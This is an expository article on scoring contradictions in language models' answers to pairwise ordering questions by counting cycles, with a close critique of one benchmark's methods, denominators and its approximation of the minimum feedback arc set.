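# Measuring contradictions in language models' answers to pairwise questions by counting cycles

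## What a contradiction between answers is

A large language model is a program that learns from a great deal of text how to continue text, which lets it answer questions. Many tests compare a model's answers with an answer key, but some compare the answers with one another. In one such test, a researcher chooses objects that have a natural order, such as people by date of birth or cities by longitude, asks the model about two of them at a time, and checks whether any single order fits all the answers. If none does, the answers contradict each other. Lin, Tao and colleagues (2025) turned this check into a score in *Existing LLMs Are Not Self-Consistent For Simple Tasks*, ran it on twelve models, and found that each gave contradictory answers on at least one task.

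Suppose a researcher asks a model whether Anna or Boris was born first, and it answers Anna. It also says that Boris was born before Clara and that Clara was born before Anna. Any two of these answers could be true together, but all three cannot, because Anna would have to be older than Boris, Boris older than Clara, and Clara older than Anna.

The contradiction is easier to see if we write the three names at the corners of a triangle and draw an arrow for each answer, from the older person to the younger. The arrows run from Anna to Boris, from Boris to Clara, and from Clara back to Anna, so following them never leads to a youngest person.

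In a relation graph like this, the objects are points and each answer the model gives is an arrow. A cycle is a chain of two or more arrows that returns to its start. A cycle of three, as with Anna, Boris and Clara, is called a circular triad, a term from Kendall and Smith's 1940 work on human judges. A cycle of two is called a two-way contradiction, and it can appear only if the researcher asks about the same pair in both orders. If the model answers "before" when asked whether Anna was born before or after Boris, and "before" again when asked whether Boris was born before or after Anna, the graph has an arrow in each direction between them. Lin and colleagues ask about every pair in both orders, so their graphs can contain two-way contradictions.

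Much of the older theory leaves out cycles of two objects because it deals with tournaments, which are relation graphs with exactly one arrow between every two objects. A sports league forms a tournament if each team plays each other team once and no match ends in a draw. Maas, Bezembinder and Wakker (1995), in *On solving intransitivities in repeated pairwise choices*, accordingly define a cycle as having at least three objects.

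### The two rules, and why they are enough

A relation R such as "older than" obeys two rules. It is asymmetric, meaning that if x is older than y, then y is not older than x (xRy implies not yRx). It is also transitive, meaning that if x is older than y and y is older than z, then x is older than z (xRy and yRz imply xRz).

A two-way contradiction violates asymmetry. The method in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) scores sets of true-or-false labels partly by their logical consistency, and asymmetry is the only rule it applies to comparisons: "lying is more harmless than honesty" and "honesty is more harmless than lying" can't both be labelled "true". A circular triad satisfies asymmetry, because no two of its arrows join the same pair, but it violates transitivity. Maas and colleagues count eight possible sets of answers for three objects with one answer per pair. In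 six of them, one object wins twice, another once and the last never, which gives an order. In the other two, each object wins once. These are the circular triads, one for each direction round the triangle.

Checking for cycles is sufficient because answers that form no cycle always fit at least one order. If a relation graph has no cycle, some object has no arrow pointing at it. Otherwise, following arrows backwards would eventually lead to an object already visited, since there are finitely many objects, and that loop would be a cycle. The object with no incoming arrow can go first in the order. Removing it and its arrows leaves a graph that still has no cycle, so the same argument gives the second object, then the third, until all the objects are in order and every arrow points forward. A graph with a cycle fits no order, because every arrow in the cycle would have to point forward, but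 the last one leads back to the start.

An acyclic graph can fit more than one order if the researcher has skipped some pairs. For example, if the model has placed Anna before both Boris and Clara, but nobody has asked it about Boris and Clara, two orders fit. Once the model has answered for every pair, an acyclic graph fits exactly one order.

In a tournament, the search can be limited to circular triads. Chatterjee and Bhattacharya (2026), in *Transitivity in Inhomogeneous Random Tournaments*, restate the classical result that a tournament fits a ranking if and only if it contains no circular triad, because every longer cycle contains one. Suppose the arrows run from A to B, B to C, C to D and D back to A. If the arrow between A and C points to A, then A, B and C form a triad. If it points to C, then A, C and D form one. A cycle of five or more objects can be shortened in the same way,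 one step at a time, until it yields a triad. This also holds if there is a second arrow between the same two objects, so if a model has answered for every pair in both orders and its answers conflict, they contain a two-way contradiction or a circular triad. The argument fails on an incomplete graph, because without the questions about A and C and about B and D, the cycle of four contains no triad.

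### Which relations have to obey the rules

"Older than" is asymmetric and transitive because every person has one date of birth, and the order of dates has both properties. "North of" has them too, because it compares latitudes.

Defensible answers about which place is east of another can form a cycle, because the Earth is round. Tokyo is east of Delhi, Los Angeles is east of Tokyo across the Pacific, London is east of Los Angeles, and Delhi is east of London. This problem doesn't arise in the tests of Lin and colleagues, because the real places are all in the United States and the models have to compare the longitudes of their geographical centres.

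Other relations need not follow these rules. "Is a friend of" normally runs both ways, and a friend's friend may be a stranger, so a cycle in a graph of friendships is not a contradiction. "Is the father of" is asymmetric but not transitive, since a father's father is a grandfather. Lin and colleagues include a family-tree task alongside the dates and places, with the different rule that relations must combine as they do in a genealogy.

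Much of the older literature is about preferences, which can form a cycle without any answer being mistaken. A tenant may choose flat A over flat B for the rent, B over C for the light, and C over A for the location. The review *Models for Paired Comparison Data* (2012) notes that choices can be systematically intransitive when objects have several aspects and people judge by a different one in each comparison. Maas and colleagues, whose method grew out of decisions about treating cancer of the larynx, ask for each choice several times. If a judge's choices are stable but form a cycle, the procedure stops and they recommend re-examining the data, because the cycle may be genuine. A cycle in answers about birth dates, however, always contains at least one false answer.

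Ties are the only real complication with dates. *Inconsistency in the ordinal pairwise comparisons method with and without ties* (Kułakowski, 2017) shows that allowing "equal" as an answer raises the number of kinds of triad from two to seven, and that two of the five new kinds are inconsistent. Lin and colleagues avoid this by accepting only "before" or "after", but one of their datasets consists of twenty artworks released between 2000 and 2009, so some must share a year. A model that can produce only the year of release has no good reason to choose either answer for those pairs, so a contradiction there is more forgivable, though it still counts as one.

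### Consistent answers can be wrong

A model's answers are consistent if they don't contradict each other, whether or not they match the facts. Two invented models show how much consistency and accuracy can differ. Both are asked about pairs of six American cities, listed here from west to east: San Francisco, Denver, Chicago, Atlanta, New York and Boston. For simplicity, each model answers once for each of the fifteen pairs.

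The first model reverses every answer. It puts Boston west of New York, New York west of Atlanta, and so on through all fifteen pairs. Its error rate is 100%, but it has no contradictions, because a reversed order is still an order and contains no cycles. The second model answers fourteen pairs correctly and makes one mistake, putting Boston west of San Francisco. That mistake gives it an error rate of under 7% but four contradictions, one circular triad for each of the four cities in between. For example, it puts San Francisco west of Denver, Denver west of Boston, and Boston west of San Francisco. Chicago, Atlanta and New York each form the same kind of cycle with San Francisco and Boston.

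The number of cycles also depends on which pair the model gets wrong. If the second model had instead misordered Chicago and Atlanta, which are neighbours in this order, its error rate would have been the same, but there would have been no cycles because its answers would fit an order with those two cities swapped. Counting cycles therefore detects a lone error between distant objects but can miss one between neighbours.

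A cycle in a relation like "east of" therefore proves that at least one of its answers is false, but an absence of cycles doesn't prove that the answers are true. Most of the method's appeal is that it can reveal an error without anyone looking up a longitude. Lin and colleagues describe a model that places every country at the North Pole and gives each an area of one square metre, so its answers are coherent but useless. They call what this model lacks "reality-alignment", and they define their score so that it becomes the error rate when the true order is supplied. Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Rank?*, consider the higher-stakes ranking of homeless households for housing and emergency patients for treatment, and likewise warn that counting cycles cannot detect a judge that is biased in a perfectly consistent way.

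### From human judges to language models

Kułakowski traces pairwise comparison to Ramon Llull, who proposed a voting system based on it in the thirteenth century, and then through Condorcet in the eighteenth to Thurstone's psychological measurements in the early twentieth. In 1940, Kendall and Smith introduced a test of the judge based on contradictions between the judge's comparisons. They classified every set of three objects as consistent or circular, counted the circular ones, and compared the count with the largest possible for that number of objects. Researchers still use the resulting coefficient.

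Slater (1961), in *Inconsistencies in a schedule of paired comparisons*, complained that Kendall and Smith had given only simplicity and convenience as reasons for counting cycles of three. He instead counted the fewest answers that would have to be reversed to make all of the judge's answers fit a single order of the objects. For the model that misplaced Boston, Kendall and Smith's count is four and Slater's is one.

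Early consistency tests of language models instead used rules about the world. *BeliefBank* (Kassner, Tafjord and colleagues, 2021) gave a question-answering model simple statements about animals and plants to accept or reject. It then checked the answers against 2,612 constraints drawn from existing databases of common knowledge, many of them selected and filtered by hand. One constraint was that if something is a dog, it has a tail, and another was that nothing is both a bird and a fish. The model's answers satisfied 72.5% of the constraints whose condition it had accepted. Its failures included accepting that a poodle is a bathroom.

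Kassner and colleagues then added a second program that flipped whichever answers clashed most with the rest. Consistency rose to 96.0%, and accuracy, on a scale that penalises both false acceptances and missed truths, rose from 69.3 to 85.8. Greater consistency usually brought greater accuracy, but not always. For example, the model had correctly rejected "a rat is a cat", but rats catch mice and have tails, so several weak constraints pointed towards cats and the program flipped the right answer to a wrong one. These figures describe a 2021 model and are only of historical interest. The method's difficulty remains, though, because somebody has to supply the constraints, and many of them have exceptions, such as dogs without tails.

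An order relation removes the need for the list, because asymmetry and transitivity have no exceptions and apply to any set of people or places. Lin and colleagues took this approach in June 2025. They describe their work as, to their knowledge, the first attempt to measure a model's self-consistency systematically, but BeliefBank seems to contradict that. Their score counts the arrows that point against a chosen order, so it is close to Slater's measure, although they cite neither Slater nor Kendall and Smith. Their contribution was to apply such a score to many models' answers about simple facts, with questions asked both ways round. Pokharel and colleagues have since applied Kendall and Smith's own coefficient to three language models as judges of need.

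### Another meaning of "self-consistency"

Lin and colleagues call the property they measure self-consistency, which causes confusion because the word also names a technique for getting better answers. In that technique, a program asks the model one question several times, with some randomness in the replies, and keeps the most common answer. The technique concerns repeated answers to the same question, whereas cycles concern single answers to different questions. *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (2026) uses the term in another sense, for how often a model applies a concept the same way when it generates text and when it evaluates text.

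The two main senses are independent. A model might give the same cyclic answers about Anna, Boris and Clara on every run, in which case a majority vote gives the same cycle. Voting can also create a cycle when no single run contains one. Suppose three runs give the orders Anna, Boris, Clara; Boris, Clara, Anna; and Clara, Anna, Boris. Two of the three runs put Anna before Boris, two put Boris before Clara, and two put Clara before Anna.

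## Collecting the answers

Lin and colleagues build a relation graph by asking a model about one pair of objects at a time. For example, they tell the model to analyse the dates of two medieval poets, Wace and Hugh Primas, and decide whether Wace is before or after Hugh Primas. The model writes a step-by-step analysis, then completes a fixed sentence by putting either "before" or "after" between the two names. The word goes in a marked box so that a program can find it without interpreting the analysis. If the word is "before", the researchers draw an arrow from Wace to Hugh Primas, and if it is "after", they draw the arrow the other way. They also ask the question with Hugh Primas named first, and they ask about every other pair in both orders.

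The written analysis makes even a model that would normally answer at once produce a chain of thought, meaning reasoning that comes before the final answer. This gives it a chance to recall the two dates and compare them, so the test doesn't measure snap judgements. The prompt also tells the model to avoid conflicting statements, but the model can do this only within one reply. It sees one pair per prompt, so it can't check a new answer against its earlier ones, as a person filling in a questionnaire could. Its answers will fit one order only if it uses much the same dates each time.

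N objects require N(N−1) questions, because each object is named first once with each of the other N−1 named second. Twenty objects require 20 × 19 = 380 questions, and 51 objects require 51 × 50 = 2,550.

### The objects

Lin and colleagues use seven sets of objects.

| Set | Objects | Permitted answers | Questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artworks | 20 works released from 2000 to 2009 | before, after | 380 |
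| Ancient figures | 20 people | before, after | 380 |
| Recent figures | 20 people | before, after | 380 |
| US cities | 20 cities | northeast, northwest, southeast, southwest | 380 |
| US states | 51 states | the same four | 2,550 |
| Invented map | 20 numbered points | the same four | 380 in each of three versions |
| Family tree | 11 people | 31 kinship terms | 110 |

That makes 5,320 questions for each model, or nearly 64,000 for all twelve.

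Much of the real-world material comes from Gurnee and Tegmark's *Language Models Represent Space and Time* (2023). They compiled tens of thousands of names with known coordinates or dates to test whether the activity inside a model encodes where a place is or when something happened. Their lists include 31,321 songs, films and books; 37,539 historical figures; and 29,997 places in the United States. Lin and colleagues took their artworks from the first list, keeping only those with more than a million Wikipedia page views, such as the novel *Life of Pi* and the film *King Arthur*.

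The origin of some other sets is less clear. The main text of Lin and colleagues' paper credits Gurnee and Tegmark with both American sets, but a note in the appendix describes the states as an addition. The appendix is probably right, because Gurnee and Tegmark list cities, counties, zip codes, colleges, natural places and structures, but no states. The historical figures are also hard to trace. Gurnee and Tegmark record years of death, and everyone on their list died by 2000. Lin and colleagues ask about births, and their examples include Michael Jackson, who died in 2009, and Steve Jobs, who died in 2011. They may have used the larger database of notable people that both papers cite. None of this affects the cycles, but Gurnee and Tegmark's lists won't be enough to rebuild the test.

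"Ancient" is a loose label too. Lin and colleagues describe all their figures as born between 1000 and 2000, and their two examples of ancient figures, Wace and Hugh Primas, lived in the twelfth century. The two sets of people differ in fame as well as period, and a model's training data contains far more about Steve Jobs than about Hugh Primas.

The invented map and the family tree remove differences in background knowledge, because the prompt contains everything the model needs. The map has twenty points, named Object_0 to Object_19. Their x coordinates are the whole numbers from −10 to 9 in random order, and so are their y coordinates. In the first version, the model receives the coordinates of every point. In the second, it receives the distance and direction of every other point from one central point. In the third, it receives only the step from each point to the next, so it may have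 to add up as many as nineteen steps to answer a question about two points.

The family tree covers four generations, and ten facts describe it. For example, C is the son of E, A is the daughter of F, and E is the husband of F. From these three facts, the model should infer that C is A's brother. Other pairs need longer chains of inference, some of them through marriage.

### One compass answer, two arrows

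Compass directions don't form a single order. If A is northeast of B, and B is northwest of C, then A must be north of C but could be east or west of it. Lin and colleagues therefore split each answer into its two parts and keep two graphs, one for east and west and the other for north and south. Each part does form an order, so a cycle in either graph is a contradiction.

An answer such as "northeast" can be right about one direction and wrong about the other, so we can record the two directions in separate graphs, with arrows from west to east in one and from south to north in the other. If the model answers that New York is northeast of Los Angeles, we draw an arrow from Los Angeles to New York in both. If it answers that Seattle is northwest of Los Angeles, the arrow runs from Seattle to Los Angeles in the east-west graph and from Los Angeles to Seattle in the north-south graph. Both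 answers are correct. Suppose the model also puts New York southwest of Seattle instead of southeast. In the east-west graph, the arrows then run from Seattle to Los Angeles, on to New York and back to Seattle, which is a circular triad. The north-south graph has no cycle, and its arrows give the correct order of Los Angeles, New York and Seattle.

Lin and colleagues define "A is NE of B" as x_A < x_B and y_A < y_B. If x increases towards the east and y towards the north, as on an ordinary map, both inequalities are backwards. This can't change the number of cycles, because reversing an inequality reverses every arrow in the graph for that coordinate, and a cycle with all its arrows reversed is still a cycle. It would affect the error rate only if the researchers reversed the model's answers without also reversing the true order.

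### Asking one way round or both

Asking about each pair only once would halve the number of questions, but it can hide a serious fault. Suppose a model answers "before" to every question about the twenty artworks. If the researcher asks about each of the 190 pairs once, always naming the higher work on the list first, every arrow points down the list, so the graph has no cycles and the model looks perfectly consistent. If the researcher asks about each pair in both orders, all 190 pairs contain a two-way contradiction. Choosing at random which work to name first would also expose the fault, but less directly, because the contradictions could then appear only as cycles of three or more works.

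Lin and colleagues define their measure over every ordered pair, and their results confirm that they asked about each pair in both orders. They divide the number of reversed arrows by the number of unordered pairs, which is 190 for twenty objects. Under one of their scoring methods, a small model scores 112.11% on the recent figures. That is 213 reversed arrows, more than the 190 arrows the graph would contain if they had asked about each pair once. In a later experiment on repairing the graph of the states, however, the arrows on each axis add up to about 1,275, or one per pair, so they seem to have merged the two answers by then.

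Asking about each pair in both orders can't show why a model keeps answering "before". The model may favour the word itself, favour the option that the prompt lists first, or tend to treat the first-named object as the earlier one. All three tendencies produce the same answers, because "before" always means that the first-named object is earlier.

Lehmann, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Knowing the Facts but Choosing the Shortcut*, vary the question more. They ask, for example, which of two rivers is longer, and the model replies with a name instead of a relation. They use six templates for each kind of object, three asking for the larger and three for the smaller, and put the names in both orders, so every pair gets twelve prompts. If a model picks the first-named river both when asked for the longer one and when asked for the shorter, it is choosing by the name's position, not the river's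 length. The three wordings of each question also show whether a slight rewording changes the answer.

Using twelve prompts for each pair would require many more questions, 2,280 for twenty artworks and 15,300 for 51 states. Lehmann and colleagues also tell the model to give only the name, so their main results concern quick answers, while those of Lin and colleagues concern answers given after written reasoning. The same model could do badly on one test and well on the other. Lehmann and colleagues repeated their test with reasoning switched on, but only for one family of models, Alibaba's Qwen3.

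### Questions without a clear answer

When twenty artworks are spread over ten release years, at least ten pairs share a year. A model that knows only the years will contradict itself, even if it has every year right, unless it breaks each tie the same way every time. The invented map avoids this problem because no two points share an x or a y coordinate.

Historians know only approximately when Wace and Hugh Primas were born, so a model may well get the dates wrong, but it doesn't have to contradict itself. If it guessed a year for each poet and kept to those guesses, its answers would still fit an order. However, the format conceals how sure the model was. A firm answer and a blind guess produce the same arrow, so a cycle may come from confident answers or from ones the model would have declined to give if it could. Lin and colleagues let the model avoid choosing in only one side experiment,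 in which they supply contradictory facts about an invented map and allow the reply "INCONSISTENT".

The family tree has a similar gap. Strictly, the facts about C, A, E and F don't prove that C and A are brother and sister, because C could be E's son from an earlier marriage and A could be F's daughter from another. Lin and colleagues state that the ten facts determine every relation, and most readers would take them that way. But none of the permitted answers would let a model indicate that a relation is undetermined.

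States raise a further difficulty because they are areas, not points. Virginia reaches further west than West Virginia, although its centre lies further east. Lin and colleagues settle such cases by comparing centroids, the geographical centres of the states. The general template they print, however, contains only the phrase "relative position", so a model may compare borders or largest cities instead. That alone wouldn't produce a cycle, because ranking all the states by their western borders still gives a consistent order. A cycle can arise when a model compares centres for one pair and borders for another. It would be a real inconsistency in how the model understood the question, but not necessarily in what it knows about geography. This hardly matters for cities, since most are small compared with the distances between them.

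### Missing and unreadable replies

A model may leave the box empty, fill it with a word that isn't on the list, or never reach the final sentence. Lin and colleagues don't explain how they treated such replies, but two of the scores suggest that they left them out of both the graph and the denominator. DeepSeek-V3, a large model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, scored 18.47% on the ancient figures. No whole number of arrows out of 190 gives that percentage, but 35 out of 189.5 does, and 189.5 is half of 379, the number of answers that one missing answer out of 380 would leave. Llama-3-8B, a small model from Meta, scored 27.03% on the recent figures, which by the same arithmetic fits 50 reversed arrows out of 185, or ten missing answers.

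Leaving out an answer removes an arrow from the graph, which can break a cycle but never create one. If a model tends to fail on the pairs that are hardest for it, the missing answers are the ones most likely to have contradicted the rest, and the model will look more consistent than it is. With compass questions, one unreadable reply removes an arrow from both graphs.

Lin and colleagues seem to have deliberately left out eight questions about the family tree. Eleven people should give 110 questions, but every published score is a whole number of answers out of 102. The 31 permitted terms include no word for the relationship in four of the pairs. For instance, C is the brother of G's grandmother, but "great-uncle" is not on the list. Asking about those four pairs in both directions would add eight questions, which matches the number missing. If they did leave these questions out, that was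 sensible, because no permitted answer would have been right.

The replies that Lehmann and colleagues collect have no boxed answer, so their program looks for the name of one of the two objects. If both names appear, it looks for a phrase that shows which one the model chose. It also accepts shortened or misspelt names. It marks any other reply as unknown, and the researchers exclude that comparison from every measure. They publish their failure rates, but Lin and colleagues do not. For most models, fewer than 3% of comparisons failed on average. For Llama3-8B the average was 11.4%, and on one set of objects the rate reached 47.6%, so that model's results on that set use only slightly more than half of the comparisons.

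### Randomness in the replies

A language model produces text by giving each possible next piece a probability and then choosing one. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. At zero, the model always takes the most probable piece, which is called greedy decoding. At higher settings, it can answer the same question differently on different runs. The survey *Internal Consistency and Self-Feedback in Large Language Models* (2024) gives an example with GPT-4o, which Lin and colleagues later tested. It also cites an experiment in which taking the most common of several replies improved accuracy on a set of school mathematics problems by about 17.9%, so many single replies must have differed from the majority.

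Random sampling can produce contradictions even when the model clearly favours one answer. Suppose a model favours the right answer for all 190 pairs of artworks but gives the wrong one a tenth of the time. Its answers to the two versions of a question then conflict with probability 2 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.18, so about 34 pairs would contain a two-way contradiction. The same model would produce no contradictions if it answered at temperature zero without reasoning first.

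Lehmann and colleagues used greedy decoding unless they noted otherwise. Lin and colleagues don't give a temperature. They ran the smaller models with Llama-Factory's default settings and the larger ones through their developers' APIs. Some of their cycles may therefore come from sampling, and some differences between models may come from different settings. Asking each question several times, as Maas and colleagues do with human judges, would show which contradictions persist, but Lin and colleagues don't report doing this.

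### Asking for the numbers as well

Lehmann and colleagues skip most of the possible pairs, which lets them use twelve prompts for each pair they keep. They use 7,353 objects in ten groups, including 118 elements compared by atomic number, 999 rivers by length and 1,000 cities by population. Within each group, they sort the objects by their true values and divide them into a lower and an upper half. They then pair each object with one random object from each half, which mixes close comparisons with easy ones. For the 1,000 cities, this gives about 2,000 pairs out of a possible 499,500.

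A graph this sparse is of little use for finding cycles. If the pairs were chosen at random, only about ten of the 166 million sets of three cities would have all three of their pairs in the test. Lehmann and colleagues instead ask the model separately for the value of each object, such as the length of the Danube in kilometres, using three wordings and keeping the reply to which the model assigned the highest probability. Then they check whether the model's choice between two rivers agrees with the lengths it gave. Numbers can always be put in order, so this check needs only one pair at a time.

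If a reply contains several valid numbers, their program keeps the one closest to the truth. They adopted this rule because models sometimes mentioned a year alongside a population, or gave a length in two units, but it means the program uses the answer key to choose which number counts as the model's answer. This makes the numbers look more accurate than they should in the paper's most important comparison, which is between the accuracy of the models' numbers and the accuracy of their choices.

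Unlike the main test of Lin and colleagues, the separate question about numbers can help show whether a contradiction comes from recall or comparison. If a model puts Wace before Hugh Primas in one reply and after him in the next, it may have recalled different dates, or recalled the same dates and compared them wrongly. The arrows are the same in both cases, so telling them apart requires reading the written analyses or asking for the dates directly.

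## Turning the answers into a score

A cycle can result from one wrong arrow or a hundred, so a useful score has to measure how far the answers are from fitting an order. The inconsistency score of Lin and colleagues is based on the share of answers that must be removed to eliminate every cycle. The smallest set of arrows whose removal does this is called the minimum feedback arc set.

Finding the minimum feedback arc set is the same problem as finding the order with the fewest reversed edges, which are arrows that point against the order. Alon explains why in *Ranking tournaments*. If we remove a feedback arc set, the remaining arrows fit some order, so only the removed arrows can point against it. Conversely, if we start from any order and remove every arrow that points against it, no cycles remain. The size of the minimum feedback arc set is therefore the number of reversed edges in the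 best order, which is what Slater counted in 1961.

When a researcher asks about each pair both ways round, part of this number is easy to find. A two-way contradiction always produces one reversed edge, because its two arrows point in opposite directions and any order agrees with only one of them. Charbit, Thomassé and Yeo (2007) therefore note in *The Minimum Feedback Arc Set Problem is NP-hard for Tournaments* that deleting a two-way cycle lowers the minimum by exactly one. The other pairs are harder, because the model's two answers agree but may form part of longer cycles. If an order goes against the model's answers on such a pair, it adds two reversed edges.

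### Why the minimum is hard to find

Twenty objects have about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ possible orders, and 51 objects have about 1.6 × 10⁶⁶, so trying them all is impractical. A cleverer method might avoid most of that work, but probably not all of it. In *Reducibility among Combinatorial Problems*, Karp (1972) listed 21 problems, with the feedback arc set problem as number eight, and showed that either all of them have an algorithm whose running time is bounded by a polynomial in the size of the input, or none does. Nobody has found such an algorithm, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists.

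Karp's result covers relation graphs in general. Alon, and separately Charbit and colleagues, proved that the problem is just as hard for tournaments, which have exactly one arrow for every pair. Both proofs start from an arbitrary graph and replace each object with a large number of copies. They then fill in the missing pairs with arrows arranged so that any order gets close to half of them wrong. These extra arrows add nearly the same number of reversed edges to every order, so the minimum for the original graph can be worked out from the minimum for the tournament. A fast algorithm for tournaments would therefore solve the general problem too. So would a fast algorithm for graphs with two answers per pair, because doubling every arrow of a tournament produces such a graph.

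Lin and colleagues use an approximation, citing Karp on the problem's hardness. Hardness in this sense describes how quickly the work grows with the number of objects, so an exact answer can still be practical for twenty. Baharev, Schichl and colleagues (2021), in *An Exact Method for the Minimum Feedback Arc Set Problem*, cite an exact method whose running time grows roughly as 2ⁿ for n objects. It builds the best order from smaller groups of objects. For each group, it finds the lowest possible number of reversed edges by trying each member in last place and looking up the stored result for the others. Twenty objects give about a million groups and ten million trials, which an ordinary computer can get through quickly.

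Lin and colleagues could therefore have computed the exact minimum for the artworks, both sets of historical figures, the cities and the invented map. The 51 states are harder because 51 objects form over two quadrillion groups. But objects that share no cycle can go into separate, smaller problems, so it may still be possible to compute the exact minimum for a model with few contradictions.

### Group, sort and count

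The approximation has three steps. The first puts two objects in the same group if we can follow arrows from one to the other and back. These groups are called strongly connected components, and an algorithm that Robert Tarjan published in 1972 finds all of them in time proportional to the number of objects and arrows. All the objects on a cycle can reach each other, so every cycle lies within one group. The groups therefore have an order, and we only ever need to remove arrows inside a group.

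The second step sorts the objects in each group by their number of incoming arrows, fewest first. If arrows run from older people to younger ones, the oldest person should have no incoming arrows and the youngest should have the most. The third step counts the arrows that point backward in this order, from a later object to an earlier one.

If the model has answered every question, the first step makes no difference. All the arrows between any two groups then point the same way, so every object in the later group has more incoming arrows than any object in the earlier one, and sorting is enough to keep the groups separate. This is presumably why the main text of Lin and colleagues' paper describes only the sorting and counting, and covers Tarjan's algorithm only with the repair method and in the appendix.

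Suppose a model compares the birth dates of every pair among four people, A, B, C and D, in both orders, which gives twelve answers. Both times, it puts A before B, B before C, and both A and B before D. It contradicts itself about the other two pairs, so one arrow runs each way between A and C, and between C and D. All four people belong to one group because the arrows run from A to B to C and back to A, and from C to D and back. The incoming arrows are as follows:

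| Person | Incoming arrows | Total |
|---|---|---|
| A | one from C | 1 |
| B | two from A | 2 |
| C | one from A, two from B, one from D | 4 |
| D | two from A, two from B, one from C | 5 |

Sorting by the totals gives the order A, B, C, D. Ten of the twelve arrows point forward, and the other two, from C to A and from D to C, point backward. Four people form six pairs, so the inconsistency score is 2/6, or 33%.

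In this case the shortcut gives the true minimum, because the two two-way contradictions share no arrow and breaking both requires removing at least two. The same reasoning gives a lower bound for any relation graph. If a graph contains ten cycles that share no arrows, at least ten arrows must be removed, though the true minimum can be higher. In *Tournament Ranking*, Song, Yang and Zang (2026) study a special class of tournaments in which the bound always equals the minimum, however the arrows are weighted, and they give fast exact algorithms for that class.

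### A factor of two

Lin and colleagues give two conflicting versions of their formula. The general definition divides the number of answers that don't fit by the number of ordered pairs, N(N−1), which is also the number of questions. The version for a model with no answer key divides by the number of unordered pairs, N(N−1)/2. They write the two as equal, but the second is twice the first. In the example, the general definition gives 2/12, or 17%, instead of 2/6, or 33%.

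The published scores must be based on the smaller denominator. With the larger one, the score of 112.11% on the recent figures would require 426 reversed edges from only 380 answers.

Dividing by N(N−1)/2, the number of unordered pairs, is a good choice because the true minimum then runs from 0% to 100%, while under the general definition it would stop at 50%. The best order never has more backward arrows than there are unordered pairs, because if more than half of the arrows point backward, we can reverse the order so that fewer than half do. A model that answers "before" to every question reaches this limit.

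The score is easy to misread because it is twice the share of the model's answers that have to be removed. A score of 20% means that a tenth of the answers have to be removed, not a fifth. Lin and colleagues introduce the idea in terms of the share, which is half the score.

### How far the shortcut can miss

Lin and colleagues acknowledge that their score is only an upper bound, since sorting by incoming arrows may not find the best order. This can happen even with a single circular triad. If the arrows run from A to B, from B to C and from C to A, each object has one incoming arrow, so all three tie. The order A, B, C has one reversed arrow, from C to A, while the order A, C, B has two, from B to C and from C to A. Three of the six possible orders have one reversed arrow and the other three have two, so the score depends on how the program breaks ties, which Lin and colleagues don't specify.

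If the model gives the same three answers when asked the other way round, every edge doubles, and each order has either two or four reversed edges. Dividing by the three unordered pairs gives a score of 67% or 133%. Large graphs are rarely this evenly balanced, but two objects often have equal counts, and the wrong choice of which to put first can add reversed edges.

Coppersmith, Fleischer and Rudra prove in *Ordering by weighted number of wins gives a good ranking* that sorting by incoming arrows never gives more than five times the minimum number of reversed edges, however ties are broken. Lin and colleagues don't cite this theorem. It covers tournaments, and also weighted graphs in which the weights of the two directions between any pair add up to one. Answers collected in both orders meet this condition if each counts as half an arrow, unless an answer is missing.

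The proof compares each object's position, counted from zero, with its number of incoming arrows. In an order with no reversed edges, the object in position k receives an arrow from each of the k objects before it and from no others, so its count equals its position. Each reversed edge adds one to the count of one object and subtracts one from the count of another. If the best order has m reversed edges, the absolute differences between counts and positions add up to at most 2m.

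Sorting by count makes the total mismatch as small as possible, so the sorted order's mismatches also total at most 2m. Since both orders are within 2m of the same counts, the objects' positions in the two orders differ by at most 4m in total. Coppersmith and colleagues also show that the numbers of reversed edges in two orders differ by no more than the total difference in positions. The sorted order therefore has at most m + 4m = 5m reversed edges.

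A score of 20% from a full set of answers could thus correspond to a true minimum as low as 4%. If the true minimum is zero, the score is exact, because five times zero is zero. The factor of five can't be improved for this method, since Coppersmith and colleagues construct tournaments on which sorting gives a result arbitrarily close to five times the minimum, even with the best possible tie-breaking. But they designed those tournaments to make sorting perform badly, and there is no reason to expect a language model's answers to be nearly as bad.

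Lin and colleagues do prove a weaker theorem, that reversing the arrows their algorithm picks out leaves a graph with no cycles, but that would be true of any order if we reversed every arrow pointing against it. Other algorithms have better guarantees. Coppersmith and colleagues describe a method by Ailon, Charikar and Newman that picks a random object, places every other object before or after it according to the arrow between them, and repeats this on each side. For tournaments, this lowers the guarantee from five times the minimum to three. Kenyon-Mathieu and Schudy (2006) give a family of polynomial-time algorithms for tournaments that can come within any chosen margin of the minimum, such as 1%.

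### When the true answers are known

The general definition also allows for facts that the researcher already trusts. Lin and colleagues write it as

I(A; C) = min |A \ B| / |M|,

where A is the set of the model's answers, C is the set of trusted facts and M is the set of all ordered pairs. B stands for any consistent set of relations that includes the trusted facts, and A \ B contains the answers of the model that are not in B. The minimum is taken over every possible B, so the formula compares the model with the consistent picture closest to its answers.

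So far we have trusted no facts, so any order has been allowed. Trusting a fact rules out some orders. If we knew that C was born before B in the example, the model's two answers putting B before C would have to be wrong, and the smallest possible number of reversed edges would rise from two to four.

If the trusted facts settle the whole order, there is nothing left to minimise, and the formula gives the error rate, which is the number of answers that disagree with the truth divided by N(N−1), the number of questions. In the example, the error rate is 2/12 (17%) if the true order is A, B, C, D, 4/12 (33%) if it is B, A, C, D, and 10/12 (83%) if it is D, C, B, A. The inconsistency score is 33% in all three cases.

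The two percentages can't be compared directly because their denominators differ. The true minimum, counted in answers, can never exceed the number of errors, because the true order is one of the orders the minimum is taken over. But in the first of these cases, the inconsistency score is twice the error rate, purely because of the denominator.

Papers also don't always make clear which formula produced a score. Lin and colleagues' scores for the invented map seem to be inconsistency scores, with unordered pairs as the denominator, although they appear under a heading about known truth, which suggests error rates. Several are above 80%, whereas a model that guessed between east and west would be wrong only about half the time. Most of the scores are also close to those from a second method, described below, that doesn't use the truth.

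### Why a family tree needs a different check

Cycles can't reveal contradictions in the family-tree task, because correct answers form cycles too. For example, when C is the father of Z and Z is the son of C, arrows run both ways between them without conflict. The same is true of cousins. Sorting people by generation would give a partial order, but it would put a mother and an aunt on the same level and miss answers that confuse the two.

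Family relations instead have a composition table, which gives the result of following one relation and then another. For example, a mother's sister is an aunt. Dates need only one such rule, transitivity, and compass directions need the same rule once for each axis.

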